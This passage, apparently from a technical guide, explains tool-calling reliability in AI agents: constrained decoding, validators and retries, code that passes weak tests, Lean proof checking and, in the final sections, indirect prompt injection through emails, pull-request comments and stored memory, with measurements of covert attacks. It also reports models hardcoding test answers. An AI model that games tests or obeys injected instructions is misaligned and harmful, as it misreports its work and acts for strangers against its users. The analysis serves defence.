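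Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case that could easily occur in a payment call. A model is about to write 89,000 in a field that accepts only digits. After "89", the mask blocks the comma, and the model, which would not have written the number without one, may continue to 890000.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed the effect in Mixtral, an open model. When asked for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1, Mixtral produced one about 90% of the time without a grammar. The researchers then used masking to impose a grammar that allowed any five-digit string beginning with 1, but only 00000 among those beginning with 0. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because whenever the model began with 0, the mask forced it to complete 00000.

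Their proposed remedy, grammar-aligned decoding, aims for the distribution a developer would get by running the model freely and discarding invalid outputs. It weights each candidate token as follows:

*q*(*v*) ∝ *p*(*v*) × *c*(*v*)

Here *c*(*v*) is the probability that the model would finish with a valid output if it wrote *v* and then continued without constraints. In the example, *c*(A) is 0.1 and *c*(B) is 1, which brings A's probability back to 47%. An ordinary mask treats every *c* above zero as 1.

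Computing *c* exactly would mean considering every possible continuation. ASAp, the method Park and colleagues developed, starts with the ordinary mask. Each time it generates an output, it finds how much probability the model gave to invalid continuations and lowers its estimates of *c* accordingly. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the estimates can take thousands of outputs to begin to settle, which is far too many for a single tool call.

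Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, did this work in advance. They generated 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, recorded which were valid, and trained a small model to predict *c* from the automaton's state and the candidate token. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with a plain mask, whereas ASAp took up to 20 times as long. The output distribution's distance from the target was a fifth to a quarter of the distance with masking. They tested formulas and database queries, but not tool calls.

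For most tool calls the distortion is probably small. Each *α* is at most 1, so masking never makes a valid output less likely than it was in the unconstrained model. It only redistributes the probability that the model would have given to invalid outputs. If a model writes a valid call 93% of the time without masking, as GPT-4o did on OpenAI's test, at most 7% of the probability can be misallocated. The distortion becomes serious when a model rarely produces the format by itself, because the model is small, the schema is unusual, or the prompt never mentions the format.

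### The dispute over format and reasoning

Models may also reason less well when they must answer in a rigid format. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with structured answers and found large drops on reasoning tasks. The worst cases had a simple cause. When asked to join the last letters of four names, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list, structured answers were often as good as free text or better.

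*Say What You Mean*, by Kurt, who works at .txt, objects to the comparison mainly because the structured and unstructured tests used different prompts. One structured prompt told the model that it must use "the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or show the expected fields. With matched prompts on Llama 3 8B, structure slightly improved scores on all three reasoning tasks, from 77% to 78% on grade-school maths, from 73% to 77% on the letter task, and from 41% to 44% on a task about tracking shuffled objects. The company has a commercial interest in the result, and the gain on the letter task amounts to about 6 of 150 questions, but the criticism of the prompts still holds. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), an outside review, called the rebuttal compelling and the original study seriously flawed, but still concluded that structure can hurt performance.

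Both sides can be right, because "structured output" covers very different grammars. *CRANE* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a grammar permitting only the final answer reduces what a model can work out, since the model does part of its reasoning by writing. Adding rules that allow free text before the answer restores that ability. This raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on symbolic reasoning tasks. The structured format in Kurt's test also had a reasoning field before the answer.

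*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the causes better by testing ten models on the same prompts with and without a mask. In six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it before any constraint was applied. Most of the loss therefore came from the request, and better masks could not have recovered it. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost nothing on average when asked for a format. With JSON enforced, they mostly did slightly better than in free text. But GPT-5.4-nano's maths score fell by 59 points with enforced XML, another data format.

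Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a much larger loss for one of the same models. On hard competition problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7% in free text and 52.5% in JSON, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in both formats. The schema had fields for the known values, the approach and a verified step-by-step solution, and many of Haiku's replies hit the length limit before they were complete. This probably explains most of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues, and it is a practical reason to keep schemas short. But GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with a length limit four times as high, so the limit does not explain the whole loss. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but the difference was only 7 answers out of 133.

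One of Fan's tests used an OpenAI setting that lets developers force the model to reply with a tool call. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the hard problems in free text but only 10% when it had to submit its answer through a forced call, because it wrote the arguments without reasoning first. When the call was optional, it used the tool on only 8 of 100 problems and solved 57%.

A common remedy is to let the model reason first and impose the format afterwards. In Fan's test, this brought Haiku from 54% back to 82%. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then switch the constraints on. Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unconstrained draft, which stays in the context while it fills in the structure. In their example, the task is to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81. When a model had to put its answer directly into a JSON field, it wrote 27,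 which is the value of 2*x* − 1. With a draft, it wrote the correct answer, 14. Across six models and four sets of problems, average accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. Reddy and colleagues attribute the gain to a higher feasible mass, meaning that a model that has already worked out the answer gives more probability to output in the required format. The draft also gives the model space to do the algebra, which may matter more.

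Current models that reason before their visible reply already work this way, so a strict schema on a short tool call should do little or no harm to their performance.

### Well-formed calls that are wrong

Chavan tested five small open models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks. Between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs matched the schema without constraints, and all did with them. The constraints eliminated some errors. For example, two models had written prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, but wrote the correct numbers once the mask ruled out the quotation marks.

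Other errors remained even with constraints. One task needed two calls, a web search and an email with the results. The smallest model made only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call. Another model made both calls under constraints, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." with nothing after the numbers. The automatic scoring still gave it full marks because it checked only that the field was present.

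On the Harbour Paper invoice, the model might call the wrong tool, such as `calculate` to find the supplier. It might enter €414.00, the price of the paper and toner without delivery. Or it might make up an invoice number if the email doesn't contain one.

A schema can encourage invented values. If `invoice` is a required field, a strict mode leaves the model no way to say that the number is missing, because the mask blocks every token that would end the call without that field. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence*, a post from another company in this business, gives the example of a receipt reader that receives a photo of an elephant. The model should reply that the photo is not a receipt, but the schema has no place for that reply.

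Developers can fix part of this by letting a field be empty. In one of OpenAI's sample schemas for meeting notes, the due date can be "null", the standard marker for no value. Developers can also list a field's permitted values. If the schema for `prepare_payment` contained every supplier number in the register, the model could not invent a number, but it could still choose the wrong one.

A tool call's form and content can fail independently, so they need separate scores. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) first checks whether the output matches the schema, then measures the share of individual values that exactly match the correct ones. If the payment call had one wrong value among its five arguments, it would pass the first check and score 80% on the second. If that value were the account number, the call would do harm despite its score, so even the second score can overstate a model's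 performance.

The best-known test of single calls is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2024. It compares the model's chosen tool and arguments with a set of accepted answers, and it includes requests that none of the tools can serve, where the model should make no call. Later versions added multi-turn conversations and longer tasks. Picard used the part with requests from real users and several tools to choose from. With dotjson enforcing the schema, three small open models got between 69.3% and 84.1% of the calls right. One of them, Qwen3-14B, scored 80.2% with dotjson and 78.2% with no constraints, but about 75% with either XGrammar or llguidance. A poorly chosen engine can therefore lower accuracy by more than a good one raises it. Even in the best case, about one call in six was wrong, which is a larger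 gap than the one between engines.

### Success on every run

In 2024 Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, introduced tau-bench to test whole conversations, which are harder than a single call. The agent talks to a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, must follow a written policy, and changes records through tools. The test compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so a polite conversation that ends in the wrong refund counts as a failure. A 2025 successor, tau²-bench, added technical support for phones, where the customer must also do some of the steps.

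tau-bench introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* separate runs of the same task. Coding tests often report pass@k, which requires only one success in *k* tries. That suits a programmer who can pick the version that works. A shop handles each customer once and needs the agent to be right every time. If an agent succeeds on *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate is

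pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

averaged over all tasks, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With 6 successes in 8 runs, for instance, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

In the first results, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but the gap between these two figures is still instructive. If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%. The real figure was much higher, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and usually failed others. An average over single runs hides this difference. An agent that succeeds half the time is far easier to deploy if it always succeeds on the same tasks, because a developer can find out which ones they are.

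Errors also accumulate within a run. If each step succeeds with probability *s* and any failure ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds only 61% of the time. To reach 95%, an agent would need about 99.9% per step.

Toolathlon, a test from October 2025, has 108 tasks across 32 applications, such as calendars, online shops and databases, with 604 tools. The best model at its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks and took about 20 turns per task. If every turn must succeed and turns succeed independently, that corresponds to a reliability of about 95% per turn, which would be a respectable score on a test of single calls.

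The formula assumes that steps fail independently, but a model that has misread the task will tend to get several steps wrong together. It is also too pessimistic where an agent can recover, for instance by trying again after an error message. But recovery depends on someone or something noticing the mistake. If the model drafts a payment of €414.00 instead of €429.00, the banking software still returns "draft_created", as it would for a valid call that served an attacker's purpose.

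## Checking outputs after they are written, and trying again

The harness can catch the mistake in the €414.00 draft by adding up the invoice lines itself and comparing the sum with the amount in the call. If they differ, it sends the model an error and asks for a new call. In outline:

```python
feedback = None
for attempt in range(3):
    draft = model(task, feedback)
    error = check(draft)
    if error is None:
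        return draft
    feedback = (draft, error)
return hand_to_person(task)
```

The harness stops after three tries because a model can repeat the same mistake indefinitely, and every try takes time and money. The last line matters too, because a payment that failed three checks should go to a person. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this loop, in which a model checks its draft with tools, writes a critique and revises. That version returns the last draft even if it hasn't passed a check, which does no harm on a test where a blank answer scores zero anyway.

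The wording of the error also affects whether the model finds its mistake. "Amount does not match the invoice lines" prompts the model to recheck the email, where it may find the delivery charge it left out. If the error is "Amount must be 429.00", the model produces a matching number sooner, but it can copy that number without finding the mistake, which leaves any other errors from the same misreading uncorrected.

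### What a pass establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | On the invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type and range | Each value has the right type and lies within set limits | Rejects an amount of −429.00, accepts 414.00 |
| Database lookup | A value agrees with a stored record | Rejects an invoice number that the company has already paid |
| Unit test | A program gives the expected output on chosen inputs | A program that totals invoices returns 429.00 for this one |
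| Proof checker | A formal statement follows from its assumptions | The program's total equals the sum of the lines on every possible invoice |
| Model grader | Another model judged the output acceptable | May notice that the draft leaves out delivery |

Schema enforcement during generation already covers the types, and sometimes the ranges. A model grader comes last because its approval is the weakest evidence that an output is correct, but it is often the only option. For example, if the email were a price quote for next month, the sum, the supplier and the invoice number could all pass their checks, and only a reader of the text would see that nobody owes anything yet.

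Guardrail systems give developers ready-made versions of these checks. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, can run them on the user's message, retrieved text, tool calls and the reply. Each check is only as reliable as the program or model that performs it. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a model trained to label a message or reply as safe or unsafe and to name the category of harm. It would label the €414.00 draft safe, because a wrong total is not a category of harm.

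### What another try buys

A validator can make two kinds of mistake. A false accept passes a bad output, and a false reject refuses a good one. Suppose a draft is right with probability *p*, the validator accepts a share *A* of wrong drafts, and it rejects a share *R* of right ones. Then *p*(1 − *R*) of all drafts are right and accepted, and (1 − *p*)*A* are wrong and accepted, so

share of accepted drafts that are right = *p*(1 − *R*) / [*p*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *p*)*A*]

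With *p* = 0.6 and *R* = 0.05, the share is 93% for *A* = 0.1 and 83% for *A* = 0.3. If the tries are independent, this share is the same on every try, and more tries only make it more likely that the user gets an answer at all. For 100 tasks, the results are as follows.

| False accept rate | Tries allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 57 | 4 | 39 |
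| 0.1 | 3 | 88 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 57 | 12 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 80 | 17 | 3 |

Using every first draft unchecked would give 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so even the weaker validator helps a lot. A false reject usually leads to one more try, while a false accept ends the loop with a wrong answer, so developers who can allow retries should mainly try to lower *A*.

Whether 83% is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, accepted answers are worth using only when the share of right ones exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong payment costs eight times as much as a right one saves, the threshold is 89%, so only the validator with *A* = 0.1 is good enough.

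### Retries on hard tasks

Real tries are rarely independent. Suppose the model reads 60% of invoices correctly every time and misreads the other 40% every time. The validator is a model grader with the same error rates as before (*A* = 0.1 and *R* = 0.05), and its verdicts vary from run to run. On the first try, 93% of accepted drafts are right, as before. The invoices that come back for a second try are nearly all misread ones, so only 44% of the drafts accepted on that try are right. The overall share of accepted drafts that are right falls to 85% with three tries allowed and 70% with ten, because each retry gives the grader another chance to pass the same mistake. A fixed program would avoid this problem, because it gives the same verdict on the same draft every time.

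Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They let models retry short programming tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, which have a few tests per task, until a program passed. They then checked the passing programs against much larger sets of tests. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A solution that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

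The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries. On the remaining tasks, programs that passed the checks were more likely to be wrong, so the share of wrong programs among passing programs rose with the number of tries. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models, even ignoring computing time, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

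Weaker models also produced more wrong programs among those that passed. Some of these models could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. For some models, the share of wrong programs rose only slowly, which Stroebl and colleagues could not explain. The models tested are now old, and the best number of tries will differ for current ones, but retrying does not remove false accepts with any model.

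### When the model checks itself

The easiest validator to set up is the model that wrote the draft. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then use the review to answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on the word problems in GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell much further on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. It must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers, so its *R* as a grader of its own work was roughly 0.5 or more.

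Even a much better reviewer would struggle with GPT-4's answers on GSM8K, because about 21 were right for each wrong one. A reviewer that caught every error but also flagged 5% of the right answers would send back slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains came from using the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K this way, but a developer who already has the answers doesn't need the model. In another case, the review prompt contained instructions that were missing from the first prompt. When the first prompt included them, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after. With nine responses in total, a debate among several copies of a model scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a simple majority vote scored 88.2%.

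CRITIC gave ChatGPT new information to use in revising its answers. The model answered a question, searched Google to check the answer, and revised it up to three times. On AmbigNQ, a set of factual questions, exact matches with the accepted answers rose from 51.8% to 62.0%. With the same prompts but no search tool, they rose only to 55.2%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the score rose from 32.7% to 40.3% with search and to 33.1% without it.

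The maths results give weaker support to the claim that self-correction needs tools. ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.5% to 78.2% when it revised its programs with a code interpreter, and to 77.0% when it revised them without one. Gou and colleagues put worked examples of critiques in their prompts, which may explain why their model did not lose accuracy as GPT-3.5 did for Huang and colleagues. Revising with tool feedback also made some right answers wrong. The AmbigNQ score was 62.0% with the ordinary loop and 69.6% when the team used the answer key to restrict revision to wrong answers, so the ordinary loop probably replaced a right answer with a wrong one on up to 8% of questions.

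Current models often recheck their work while they reason, before they reply, so figures from 2023 are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. But a model may detect a mistake without fixing it, as Yang and colleagues found with wrong interpreter results.

### Code that passes its tests and is wrong

Unit tests are the standard check on code, and SWE-bench Verified shows how much they miss. For each of its 500 problems from open-source Python projects, an agent gets a description of the problem and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch counts as a solution if it passes the project's own tests. The developers wrote those tests for one particular fix and had no reason to anticipate every incorrect patch.

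In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. They first had a model write tests for code that the patch affected but the old tests never ran. Then they had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and added tests to catch them. One problem, from the web framework Django, required passing a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though the agent had left out the conversion that other values, such as numbers, would need.

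The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. If the new tests were always right and the old ones rejected no good patches, 37.8 of that agent's patches per 100 problems were wrong and the old tests accepted 16.6 of them, a false accept rate (*A*) of about 0.44.

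But some of the new tests were wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies, that the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 problems and found 53 where a new test depended on some detail of the developers' own patch. The team revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but may have missed others. Existing tests can have the same fault. OpenAI points out in a discussion of coding evaluations that tests developers write to validate a specific change can reject other valid solutions.

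Other audits also found that the tests let wrong patches through, though they counted different things. *UTBoost* (2025) found 26 problems in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those problems (15.7%) were wrong. According to Wu, Feng and colleagues, UTBoost's corrections to the program that reads the test logs also changed the outcome for 79 patches, so the recorded result of a test may be wrong too.

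PatchDiff, another study in their audit, compared 877 passing patches with the developers' versions and found that 260 behaved differently on some input. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. The description of a problem often does not specify what the program should do, and a better test cannot resolve that.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked software project maintainers whether they would accept patches that had passed automated tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments as a human developer would, so METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. But the result does mean that a patch that passes its tests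 should usually still be reviewed.

A new bug usually has no test yet, so many agents write their own. These tests are a weak filter. In one experiment that Wu, Feng and colleagues cite, only 47.8% of the fixes that passed model-written tests were correct by the benchmark's standard, and the tests rejected 80% of the correct fixes. In another, the best set-up wrote tests that distinguished the faulty program from the repaired one on 59% of tasks. The tests did that and also classified every sampled patch correctly on only 9% of tasks. When the same model writes both the test and the patch, both may reflect the same misreading of the problem, and the wrong patch then passes.

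### Fitting the code to the test

Returning the error message changes both *p* and *A*, because the model may fix its mistake or may change the code just enough to pass. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 repair tasks that measured both effects. Among first drafts that passed model-written tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o failed a hidden evaluation. After the models revised their code in response to test results, 22 more patches from each model passed the model-written tests, but the number that also passed the hidden evaluation rose by only 8 for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o. Revision therefore produced more good patches, but it also raised the share of bad ones among those that passed the model-written tests, from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o.

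In the extreme case, the code does nothing except pass. If the only test of an invoice program is the Harbour Paper invoice, this passes:

```python
def total(lines):
    return 429.00
```

Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that the model sometimes wrote code for the particular test cases instead of a general solution. Stroebl and colleagues warn that training could make this more common, since a model rewarded for passing imperfect tests may learn to exploit their weaknesses.

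A program can also defeat its test without any model planning it. In some early research on automatic repair, the program being repaired was the PHP interpreter, and the test setup used the patched interpreter to help judge its own tests.

The main defence is to withhold some tests from the model until it has finished. Once a model has revised its code in response to a test, passing that test is weaker evidence that the code is correct, though the test can still catch later breakage. The test files and the program that reads the results should also be stored where the model's code cannot change them.

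### Proof checkers and the Riemann hypothesis

A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones someone chose to test. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes both a theorem's statement and its proof as code. A comparatively small program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic. Writing such proofs used to take years. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

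For a sound proof checker, *A* is zero, so the formula gives 100% for any *p* above zero. A model that fails 9,999 times and succeeds once has still proved the theorem, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to unlimited retries.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day. Yet the next day Lean's users certified it as correct. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four grounds:

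- The statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it beforehand.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge had proved with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and found them identical.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. They ran on a plain data file, so any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

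Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a separate check on university computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker, nanoda, also went through the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind the theorems and found no errors. Understanding the proof is taking longer. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not itself fully prove.

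### Bugs in the checker

Several checkers were used because Lean's kernel had recently accepted an invalid proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple sequence of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

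The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. If two checkers each accepted one false proof in a thousand and their errors were independent, both would accept one in a million. That calculation fails when a person or program searches for a false proof that both accept.

Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker's code, but it assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. A second version, con-ron, is written in another programming language, which makes it unlikely that a compiler bug would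 go unnoticed. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to.

### Whether the theorem says what people meant

No checker can determine whether a formal statement is the one people wanted to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. A few lines of code define Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

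People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but easier than the intended one is more dangerous, since its proof will pass every check. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also points out that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because Mathlib already contained a statement that people had checked.

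Many results have no such statement ready. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its AI. According to the Xena blog, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but the code for about 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of pages. To confirm that the formal statement is right, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. By mid-November the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them.

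A formal proof is also weak evidence that the written proof accompanying it is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. It found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written argument. An AI that translates a flawed proof into Lean can repair or replace steps until Lean accepts the result. The theorem is then proved, but anyone who wants to rely on the written argument still has to check it by hand.

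## Malicious instructions hidden in tool results

The errors described so far were accidents, such as a model leaving out a delivery charge or a search engine returning an outdated page. But tool results also contain text written by strangers, who can include instructions for any AI agent they expect to read it. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, requires no access to the model, the harness or the user's account.

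### Why injections work

Suppose Harbour Paper ends its email with a line asking AI assistants to mention its summer sale. When the employee asks for the payment as before, the model calls `read_email`, and that line enters the context with the rest of the message. Training has made the model likely to follow requests in its context, so it might reply that a draft for €429.00 awaits approval and that Harbour Paper has a summer sale. The supplier would in effect have written part of the reply, even though every program worked as its developers intended.

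A request to pay into a different account would reach the model in the same way. The new account number would fit the schema and the amount would still equal the sum of the invoice lines, so the call would pass checks on form and arithmetic. Only a comparison with the supplier register, or careful review by the person approving the draft, would catch the change.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for something like a name, and a poorly written program pastes them into its own command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. Language models have no equivalent protection, because nothing in the token sequence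 enforces whose instructions the model follows. Role labels and training only shift the model's probabilities.

Early prompt injections mostly came from users typing instructions to a chatbot. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits that paper with demonstrating data theft and other attacks in deployed systems.

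Tool results are meant to influence the model, so a harness cannot solve the problem by blocking that influence. The invoice email is supposed to determine how much the assistant pays, and a project's installation notes are supposed to determine which commands a coding agent runs. An injection can also succeed without stopping the agent from doing the user's task. In the INFUSE tests, which plant instructions where command-line agents will read them, GPT-5 often treated those instructions as steps the task required and carried them out alongside the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

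### Acting with someone else's permissions

The assistant has access to the company's banking software that Harbour Paper lacks. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. PolicyLayer's *Confused Deputy* credits the idea to Hardy (1988) and defines it as a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority for the wrong person. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a computer's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

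*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing and reviewing code, could make an AI coding agent access sensitive data with a developer's permissions. The text was in a hidden comment in the description of a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The website does not display such comments, so a developer who read the request in a browser would see nothing unusual, but an agent that fetched it through Microsoft's MCP server would receive the comment. According to Aviatrix, a network security company, the server had no guardrails against injection when it handled these descriptions, and the agent's actions could extend to other projects.

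Ordinary access controls offer little protection here because they check permissions, and the developer is allowed to open the other project. The system has no record that the instruction to open it came from someone else.

### Where the instructions come in

An attacker needs only a place where an agent will read and a stranger can write. Most workplaces have many.

| Entry point | Who can write there |
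| --- | --- |
| Web page | The site's owner, and often commenters and advertisers |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address |
| Support ticket or bug report | Any customer, or anyone with a free account |
| Code repository | Contributors, and the makers of any package the project installs |
| Group chat | Every member of the group |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent saved in an earlier session |

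Attackers can hide instructions outside the body of a document. The INFUSE tests also put them in file names, configuration files, archives and terminal output, which is the text a program prints while it runs. Images can contain instructions too, as can tool descriptions supplied by outside companies.

Stored memory makes an injection last longer. Some agents save notes for later sessions, and an instruction that gets into those notes comes back even after the user has deleted the original email. By then it looks like the agent's own record instead of a stranger's text. Zhao and colleagues cite research that found this kind of silent memory pollution during background work by OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines.

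### The lethal trifecta

An injection can steal data only if the agent has all three capabilities in what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

The invoice assistant has the first two capabilities, because it reads an inbox and a supplier register, and outsiders write some of the emails. It has no tool for sending messages, and its payment drafts stay inside the banking software. But outside communication is easy to overlook, since Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image. The requested address can contain the stolen data. A link that the user clicks can send out data in the same way. If the employee's chat window loads images from the web, the assistant may have all three capabilities without anyone having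 planned it.

Willison lists 17 reported cases in commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot (the EchoLeak flaw). The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Injection is still possible after such a fix, but the approach is sensible because a vendor can list the routes out of its product, but not every wording of an attack.

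The fix does not help people who assemble their own set of tools. MCP makes it easy to combine an inbox tool from one company with a web tool from another, and neither company can see that the combination completes the trifecta. A single server can also complete it. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and it could create pull requests that exposed the private code.

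The trifecta rule addresses only data theft, so an agent that satisfies it can still do harm. Untrusted content and a tool that can change something are enough to make an agent pay the wrong account or delete a folder, even with no channel back to the attacker. Removing the invoice assistant's web access would protect the supplier register from theft, but an attacker could still tamper with the payment.

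### What the user gets to see

Researchers measure how often injections succeed by giving an agent a task, planting an instruction in something the agent will read, and checking whether the agent follows it. Two test sets from 2024 established this method. InjecAgent put instructions into the output of simulated tools and tested a single step. AgentDojo let the agent work through several steps in a simulated environment that changed with its actions.

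Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, used a version of AgentDojo with 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, set in banking, travel, an office workspace and the chat service Slack. The attacker controls only the content of tool results and can't see the developer's instructions or the tool definitions. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task, whether or not the user could notice. Lee and colleagues divide these successes into two kinds, so that

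attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

where each rate is a share of all runs. A success is overt if the agent's final reply reveals the injected action or its effects, and covert if it does not. GPT-4o read the replies and decided which they were, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of a second model and of people.

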